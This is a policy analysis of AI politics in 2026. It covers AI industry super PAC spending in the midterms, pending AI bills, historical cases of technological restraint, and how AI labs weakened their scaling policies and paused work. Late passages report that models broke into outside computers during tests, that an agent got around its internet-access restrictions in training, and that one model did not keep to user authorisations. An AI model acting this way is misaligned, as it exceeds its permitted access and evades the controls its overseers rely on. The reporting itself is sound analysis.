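Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but a PAC can get almost any win rate by choosing which races to enter. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose model the AI networks copied. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to losing candidates.

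A PAC's win rate can be a misleading measure of its influence. Suppose one PAC backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97% chance of winning, and 8 in difficult races, each with a 30% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it can expect about 41 wins out of 48. Suppose another PAC backs 2 candidates in safe seats and 15 in close races, and its money raises each close candidate's chance from 45% to 55%. It can expect about 10 wins out of 17, a much worse record than the first PAC's, even though only the second PAC's money made a difference.

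The real networks were not very different from each other, but Leading the Future did spend mostly on safe seats in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. To find out what the money achieved, someone would have to compare the funded candidates with similar ones who got none, so a single race isn't enough. For example, Public First spent more than $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly won her primary. The money may have won her the primary, but her progressive challenger might have voted for much the same AI laws.

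Leading the Future's allies made their biggest general-election bet on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Reports differ on how much AI money backed Graham, giving figures of over $2 million, more than $4.1 million and $4.8 million. The lowest covers only American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future. The highest also includes a closely linked committee, Building the Future, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. Miller and colleagues give the same total but attribute all of it to Building the Future, working through two arms. NDTV Profit's $4.1 million is a minimum for the network and may come from an earlier count. The three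 figures overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money more than once.

The national totals also count different things. Stan reports $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, while the networks' own totals come to at least $117 million. Part of the gap is probably money that both sides spent on state elections.

### When voters start to care

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has a theory that fits these results well. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan wrote their rules on corporate takeovers. Few voters follow that subject. Company managers usually got the rules they wanted, because they knew more about takeovers than politicians and journalists did and often sat on the committees that drafted the rules. Culpepper calls this *quiet politics*. When voters care about an issue,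 politicians can win or lose elections over it, reporters look harder at what companies tell them, and the managers' expertise and access count for less.

AI got fairly little political attention until about 2025. Industry money then helped to raise its profile. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that the fight over that money gave voters another reason to notice AI. By October 2026 Altman was saying that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's spending.

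Culpepper's theory gives less reason for optimism after a law passes. Someone has to decide what an adequate audit is, which incidents count as serious and how much computing power brings a model under the rules. Voters don't follow such questions, so companies regain their old advantages. The EU's decision to postpone parts of its AI Act, for instance, attracted far less attention than the Act itself. Blocking an American law is also much easier than passing one, so the industry needs only a few allies who can block bills.

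### Will data-centre anger reach frontier models?

Most angry voters are not worried about extinction. In a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Anyone who hopes that public anger will reduce catastrophic risk has to explain how complaints about jobs, children and electricity bills would lead to limits on frontier models.

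Alex McCoy, who works on building left-wing support at the campaign group Humans First, thinks people's different complaints about AI are all about a few billionaires whom nobody can hold to account. He argues that Congress will legislate anyway, and that groups with organised supporters will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares mainly about extinction but thinks advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He thinks the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a populist campaign could waste both. He also fears that a coalition with many demands will drop the demand about extinction first, because it matters least to most members.

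Leicht's fear is reasonable because politicians can satisfy most of these voters without affecting what companies train. A county can refuse planning permission, a state can make data centres pay more for electricity, and Congress can protect children from chatbots. Foushee's first promises after the election were to regulate chatbots and to demand transparency and technical standards for generative AI. But a bill on a popular subject can include provisions that few voters have heard of. Trahan's revised bill would make companies disclose and audit their use of recursive self-improvement. Hardly anyone voted on that issue in November, but the large number of people who voted about AI gives her a better chance of passing the bill.

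### The next Congress

From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 seats in the Senate. Lau and colleagues write that the party is eager to investigate technology companies but has not agreed on what legislation to pass. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members, plans to write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

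The most restrictive bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. The bill contains safety advocates' most radical demand, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which suggests that advocates have had at least some influence. Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February.

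On November 30 Amodei published a rival outline. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more capable ones. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the outline would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can yet test reliably for a model's future dangers, so official approval might only make dangerous work look safe.

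| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it could require | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety plans before training, a way to shut models down, audits | Perhaps, through a court |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety plans, incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reports | No |
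| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Tests, risk reduction, withdrawal from sale | Not directly |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Not passed | Published safety plans, audits every six months | No |
| Amodei's outline | Not yet a bill | Risk assessments before training, waiting periods, government power to block models | Yes, in some cases |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Introduced | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Yes |

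Only two proposals in the table could clearly stop a training run, and they are the furthest from becoming law. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. They could abolish the filibuster with their own votes, but Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each house, including at least 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, about 31 House Republicans.

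The White House wants a single national rulebook with few obligations. Its March 2026 policy framework favoured existing agencies over a new regulator and opposed state laws on how companies develop models. It has made exceptions when a model alarmed officials, as Mythos did, and in September it persuaded six technology companies to sign a voluntary safety accord. Trump might therefore sign a narrow bill about dangerous models after another scare, but it is hard to imagine him signing the Sanders–Casar bill.

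State governments can act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more states in November and will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011. A governor who wanted to revive the stronger parts of SB 1047 would not need Trump's signature, but the affected company would probably challenge the law in court and might threaten to leave the state.

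## Has a technology this valuable ever been held back?

The bills that could clearly stop a training run are far from becoming law. Many people think such a law would fail anyway, because whatever is profitable and possible eventually gets built. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, takes roughly this view in his book *The Coming Wave*. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) quotes his claim that for general-purpose technologies like electricity, "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan's shoguns shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave way. In Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist regards such arguments as the latest form of technological determinism.

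The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a more careful version, the *technological completion conjecture*. He suggests that if scientific progress doesn't stop, humanity will eventually develop all the important basic capabilities that are possible. That may well be true, but "eventually" allows for long delays, and Harrison asks whether the long run means a year, a decade or 300 years. The fatalist needs the stronger claim that nobody can hold AI back even for as long as safety work would take.

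### Technologies people left alone

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have pursued far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. Examples include nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume, even when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

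Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It has investigated three: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but most of that value would go to the world at large. Similarly, Pfizer and Moderna would not have earned trillions by finishing their covid vaccines a month or two sooner. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show much resistance to temptation.

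Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has the longest list of technologies that were held back. His examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some governments dropped these projects because they feared the risks, others because of cost or bureaucratic feuds. A list like this can't show which reasons mattered most, so six cases are worth looking at more closely.

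### The ozone layer

In June 1974 two chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which filters out dangerous ultraviolet light. CFCs were in refrigerators, aerosol cans, mattresses and car dashboards. Several countries banned them in most aerosols within a few years, before anyone had proved the theory, but worldwide use kept growing. In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica had thinned sharply.

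*A success in the making* (2012), a history by the UN Environment Programme, gives great weight to industry's change of position. Producers had opposed any controls without proof that CFCs were to blame for ozone loss. In 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and an industry alliance backed global limits. The following year 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve their use of CFCs and freeze their use of halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. But it let governments tighten these limits without waiting for each country to ratify the change. In 1992 they agreed that rich countries would give up halons by 1994, although five years earlier they had thought halons indispensable. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and it gave poorer countries extra time and,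 later, money. Every country has now joined, and UNEP says they have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances.

DuPont gave up relatively little, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it expected to sell the replacements. It also feared that the US would regulate CFCs unilaterally, leaving foreign competitors free to keep selling them.

At least one group of producers cheated. University of Bristol's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* describes a rise in CFC-11 emissions from 2013, three years after a global production ban took effect. Scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China by measuring the air, and publicised the rise in 2018. NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* reports that emissions began to fall soon afterwards. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) reports that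 those from eastern China were back to their earlier level by 2019. The treaty could survive this because a few years of cheating did limited damage and nobody can hide a gas for long once it is in the atmosphere.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. A World Meteorological Organization bulletin (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole among the weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, but scientists quoted in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) blame an unusually strong polar vortex and still expect recovery by the 2070s.

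### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States had been developing since the Second World War. His advisers thought the weapons had little military value. Germs act slowly and unpredictably, the US already had nuclear weapons, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help poorer enemies. Nixon could make the decision himself, and no large industry stood to lose from it.

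The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It banned countries from developing or keeping biological weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed.

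Restraint therefore held in a country that had lost interest in the weapons, but failed for almost 20 years in one that still wanted them. The taboo had some effect, since the Soviet government had to keep its programme secret. Jeffrey Heninger, who did AI Impacts' case studies, notes in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that no country openly has such a programme today.

### The atomic bomb

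In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to put atomic energy under international control. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous facilities in every country, including uranium mines. No country could veto penalties for violations. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to accept inspections on American terms. It abstained when the plan came to a vote that December, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

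Researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that rivals will never consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Stalin badly wanted a bomb, so the plan might have failed whatever its terms, but the order of its steps gave him an easy reason to reject it.

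Later agreements were much narrower. By the early 1960s people were angry about radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments. In 1963 the US, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They had argued for years about how to tell an underground test from an earthquake, and they reached agreement by leaving underground tests out.

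The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. President Kennedy had worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s but gave up the idea in 1968. Harrison attributes this to cost, doubts about the bomb's usefulness and public opposition. The arms race continued anyway, and the world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. The treaties limited where countries tested bombs and how many countries had them, which was easier than limiting the arsenals of two frightened superpowers.

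### The supersonic airliner

Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the US would build a supersonic airliner, soon after Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. The government would pay most of the development cost, and Boeing later won the contract. In 1964 officials tested public tolerance of sonic booms by making 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the booms.

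Environmental groups opposed the aircraft because of its noise and possible damage to the ozone layer, and some economists thought it would never be profitable. Its supporters warned that America would lose its leadership in aviation. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end funding, the Senate by 51 to 46. The government had already spent about $1 billion. Boeing soon abandoned the project because no private investor would replace the government's funding.

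Britain, France and the Soviet Union carried on developing supersonic airliners. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but airlines operated only 14 of them, and it never recovered its development costs. The race turned out not to be worth winning, though nobody could be sure of that in 1971. American regulators banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered them to lift the ban.

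### Nuclear power

No American nuclear reactor begun after 1978 came into service until 2023, although utilities finished dozens they had started earlier. Heninger blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had made new plants cheaper by a constant fraction. Increasing returns like these can also keep a stalled technology from recovering. When companies began building fewer plants, they learned less about building them cheaply, which gave them another reason not to build.

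Regulation is only part of the explanation. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil crisis and interest rates rose, so utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. France built most of its reactors in the same period.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* traces resistance to nuclear power back to 1964, when a Californian utility cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after Chernobyl. In 2011, after Fukushima, the German government decided to close the country's reactors, and the last three shut in 2023. Harrison guesses that protests raised the probability of the German decision by 10 to 30 percentage points, but he spent only a few hours on each of his cases.

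A country can hold back a technology and be worse off for it. AI Impacts estimates that some countries lose billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by resisting nuclear power, partly because they burn more coal instead. Demand from AI companies is now reviving the nuclear industry, and Microsoft has agreed to buy 20 years of power from a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island.

### Edited babies

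In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Such *germline* changes can pass to future generations. Scientists around the world condemned him, including many who used the same editing tool. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

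Nobody is known to have produced another edited baby since the third child from his experiment. Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement stops them. But the technique is still unreliable, and couples who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening embryos. Eight years is also a short time. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. If the research succeeds, the taboo will be harder to maintain.

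### The cases side by side

| Technology | Money at stake | Military value | Visible harm | Substitutes | Producers | Checking for cheats | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Billions of dollars of capital | Low | Ozone hole | Found within years | Few; DuPont made a quarter of CFCs | Fairly easy, by sampling air | 39 years so far |
| Biological weapons | Little | Low for nuclear powers | Mostly hidden | Nuclear weapons | A few states | Very hard | 57 years in the US; the Soviet Union cheated for almost 20 |
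| Nuclear weapons | Little outside defence contracts | Very high | Hiroshima, fallout | None equivalent | One state in 1946, nine now | Easy for open-air tests, hard for hidden work | Baruch Plan failed; 1963 test ban has held for 63 years |
| American supersonic airliner | About $1 billion already spent | Low | Sonic booms | Ordinary jets | Three projects worldwide | Very easy | 55 years so far |
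| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year | Mostly indirect | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Few reactor makers, many utilities | Easy | About 45 years in the US |
| Germline editing | Small so far | Low | None proven in the three children | Embryo screening | Any capable fertility laboratory | Hard before a birth | 8 years so far |

No technology in the table combined great commercial value with great military value. Where the military value was highest, governments accepted only partial limits. Visible harm encouraged restraint, but DuPont and Congress also found it easier to give up a technology when there were other ways to cool refrigerators or cross the Atlantic.

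### Where AI looks harder

By those standards AI is a difficult case. Far more money is at stake than in any of the six cases, and much of the revenue goes to the companies that build AI, whereas geoengineering's developers would not capture much of its value. When AI Impacts compared its cases with AI in 2023, it put annual funding for AI at around $100 billion. That is a small fraction of today's spending, so the same comparison would now make AI look harder to hold back. Anthropic has hardly any business besides AI, while CFCs were only a sideline for DuPont. AI also has more uses than an airliner or a refrigerant, so more industries would object to a broad ban.

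AI is also easier to copy, because anyone who obtains a trained model can send it across the world as a file. AI Impacts adds that inspectors would notice a nuclear power station early in its construction, but might struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine.

One failure could also do much more damage. Ten producers of CFCs do roughly ten times the harm of one, so a treaty that stops nine of them prevents most of that harm. If a single misaligned superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe, stopping nine of ten AI producers would not be enough. Suppose each producer independently has a 90% chance of obeying a ban. The chance that all of them obey is 73% with three producers but only 35% with ten. An AI treaty as successful as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limited the number of nuclear states without keeping it at one, might still fail to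 prevent a catastrophe.

Maas identifies three features that made it easier for one country or company to stop developing a technology: a long development period with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. In 2022 he judged that AI had these features weakly or not at all. The first two still look weak, because several companies are developing AI and they sell each new model while they work on the next. The midterm polls suggest that public aversion has grown a great deal since then.

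### Where AI looks easier

Frontier AI is easier to restrict than most of the six technologies in one respect, because it depends on advanced chips, which are scarce. Plan A relies on that scarcity. Biological weapons, by contrast, need only pathogens and laboratory equipment that have many innocent uses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also points out that most frontier development takes place in the United States, which could start a short pause by itself.

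*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes chip monitoring much like Plan A's, along with a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing. People could keep using existing models, so the ban would cover only part of AI, as the test ban covered only part of nuclear technology. But if somebody had already built a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor what people ran, including on small clusters if those were powerful enough. Heninger argues more generally that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop it spreading, because later builders have a design to copy and know that it works.

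Better algorithms could weaken controls on chips. Heninger thinks algorithmic progress would slow sharply during a long pause because money and talent would move elsewhere. That is plausible for companies that depend on investors, but less so for a government that saw AI as a weapon.

Some developers also want limits. Hassabis and Amodei have said they would support slowing down if their competitors did, roughly the position DuPont reached in 1986. But DuPont had replacements to sell, while an AI company would have only its existing models, which would not satisfy investors who had paid for superintelligence. The request for limits helps mainly by making it harder to accuse governments of destroying an industry against its will.

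AI Impacts also draws on medicine and nuclear power to argue that regulators tend to refuse permission, because they get blamed when something they approve goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well. An AI regulator with the power to withhold permission might behave the same way, even under pressure from a rich industry, but someone would have to create that regulator first.

### The problem with chosen cases

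One clear case of restraint would refute the claim that profitable technology always gets built, and the ozone treaty comes close to being one. Estimating how likely restraint is for AI is much harder, because we would need to know how many attempts to hold back similar technologies failed as well as how many succeeded.

These lists can't provide that number, because their compilers looked for cases of restraint. AI Impacts finds cases by brainstorming and asking around, then picks promising ones. Maas has collected about 160 candidates and says many need much more analysis. Even if all 160 were successes, the rate would be 16% if people had seriously considered restraining 1,000 technologies and 0.8% if they had considered 20,000, and nobody knows which is closer.

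Some of the candidates may not be examples of restraint. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 20th century partly because buyers thought petrol more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel further and refuel faster. Most of the six cases here have a similar weakness. Nixon gave up weapons he thought had little use, and Congress cancelled an aircraft that would probably have lost money. Neither clearly meets AI Impacts' definition of resisting a temptation.

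Maas points out that there is also an opposite bias. The weapons that governments built are well known, while the ones they rejected end up in footnotes or unopened files. Historians who find one may assume it could never have worked. This could make restraint look rarer than it was, though nobody can measure by how much.

Nuclear weapons are one of the few cases where we can roughly count the countries that pursued or considered a technology, as well as those that ended up with it. Maas counts 31 to 38 national programmes that governments started or considered. If nine countries have the bomb now, about three quarters of those programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. This is strong evidence that states can turn down powerful weapons, especially under pressure from allies who will protect them. It is weaker evidence that the first countries to reach a new weapon would hold back, and the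 front-runners matter most for frontier AI.

### Delay and refusal

Most of these cases are delays, and some have already ended. Heninger says that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, and that there is far less evidence about whether AI could be stopped for 1,000. He doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation, because either would have to persuade each new generation to keep it. But for someone who fears that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, even a 20-year delay would matter a great deal.

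Restraint can also end quickly. Climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo until the editor of a major journal discussed it openly in 2006. According to AI Impacts, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

Some worry that progress would jump after a temporary pause and cancel the delay, because chips and ideas would have accumulated in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found only one case among past technologies in which outside events paused progress and faster growth followed. This suggests that rapid catch-up is unusual, but few of those technologies had an essential input that kept improving as quickly as computer chips do. For that reason, the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also ban research into more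 efficient AI chips.

Biologists have shown how a short pause can work. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. The following February, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria. The pause could end after a few months because the researchers knew of precautions that most of them trusted. AI researchers don't yet have comparable precautions for superintelligence, so they might need a much longer pause, under far more financial pressure to end it early.

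## Have companies' own pauses and promises slowed AI?

AI companies once promised to impose such pauses on themselves. In 2023 the research group now called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) developed the idea of a *responsible scaling policy*, and Anthropic published the first one that September. A company with such a policy lists in advance the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. It tests its models as they grow. If it finds a dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready, it stops training or withholds the model until they are.

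The idea appealed to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Those who expected the tests to find nothing could accept the policy because they didn't expect it to lead to a pause, and those who expected the worst would get a pause when it was needed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar policies, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to do the same. But each company wrote its own tests and could rewrite its policy whenever it liked.

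### How the promise weakened

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy to say that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The following month Anthropic narrowed its security standard for dangerous models, which no longer required the company to protect them from theft by sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

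Anthropic made a much bigger change in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It dropped the promise to stop whenever its safeguards fell short, and would now consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish goals for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also separately listed precautions it thought the whole industry should take, but it did not promise to take them alone.

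Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone. The company also said that tests often left it unclear whether a model was dangerous, and that no company alone could provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against a hostile government. It had hoped governments would turn policies like its own into law, but they mostly hadn't.

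Chris Painter of METR replied that without fixed thresholds, dancould rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The new condition also doesn't require anyone to stop in a close race, because nobody has a significant lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes the biggest risks in close races. Anthropic's reasoning is still sound for a company that is sure its rivals won't stop, but if every company adopts it, none will stop, even if they would all be better off stopping together.

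California's SB 53 bars companies from misdescribing their safety policies, but it may not prevent this kind of weakening. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for that law. The state can presumably hold the company to that document, but not necessarily to its responsible scaling policy.

Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out. Anthropic at least tried to answer that in its 2023 policy, which named tests whose results would force a decision.

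### The pauses of 2026

Several companies stopped some of their work in 2026, though not because their scaling policies required it. The table begins in July, when employees of rival companies signed a joint letter.

| Date | Step | What stopped | For how long | Who bore the cost | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' letter | Nothing | – | Nobody | Staff of several rivals signed together |
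| August | OpenAI's first pause | Some training of models due for release; its largest planned training run | Two weeks; until August 28 | OpenAI | Anthropic paused some work too |
| August | Anthropic's pause | Outside hacking tests; riskier training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic | OpenAI had already paused |
| September 12 | Amodei's first essay | Nothing | – | Nobody yet | OpenAI matched one promise; Meta saw no need for a general slowdown |
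| Late September | OpenAI's second pause | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards | OpenAI | No |
| September 28 | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Indefinitely | OpenAI, and customers who wanted the model | No |
| September 29 | White House Accord | Nothing | – | Nobody yet | Six companies signed |
| November 30 | Anthropic's delays | Training of its next model; general release of some new models; early use of new models in research | At least six weeks; until safeguards improve; 14 days per model | Anthropic | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

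The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, commented that this would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone.

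Security failures then interrupted work more than the letter had. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI responded by stopping some of its *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. Anthropic suspended the practice environments it considered riskiest.

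These first pauses were short, and neither company stopped selling. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic described its own pause on August 31 and released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. That week Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

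In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked growth in capabilities, with some relief from competition law so they could talk to each other. He preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. According to NDTV Profit, a model that reached a certain level of capability could go no further until its developer had evidence that it was safe in specified ways. Amodei also wanted governments to seek an agreement with China. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that the industry should pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety.

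OpenAI's second pause was the broadest of the year. After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models and using them with outside tools. It said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no date. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what its users authorised. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* later said the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and the order of releases supports this. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the shelving, with restricted early access. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 the week before, and six weeks after the shelving it released Claude Fable 5.2, which took the lead on the most widely used index of AI capability.

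In the White House Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord did not require them to stop any work. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, OpenAI matched the promise to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei said they would see offices, systems and internal risk assessments, study both the training process and the finished models, and publish their findings with a few restrictions. METR took on this role at Anthropic in October, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

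Placing evaluators inside AI companies could matter more than any of the pauses. Fudenberg and Koh found that companies can hold back together only if each can quickly see that the other has stopped. An evaluator inside a rival's building could confirm this. But thezvi reports that the companies have given evaluators less than full access because full access would expose valuable trade secrets, even at a company with nothing else to hide.

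An earlier METR study shows what an outsider can learn with good access. Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let them interview staff. METR reported on November 5 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei published his call for a slowdown while METR was doing the study. Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show rivals how to speed up too.

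### The November essays

On November 30 Amodei announced the most detailed set of delays any company had made. Anthropic had moved the start of *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, from November to January for its next frontier model, and would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. He called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is that small, the company did more than its own policy required, since version 3.0 of the policy requires nothing of a company with so narrow a lead.

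Amodei also introduced a waiting period, shorter than the 60 to 90 days in his proposed law. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research right away.

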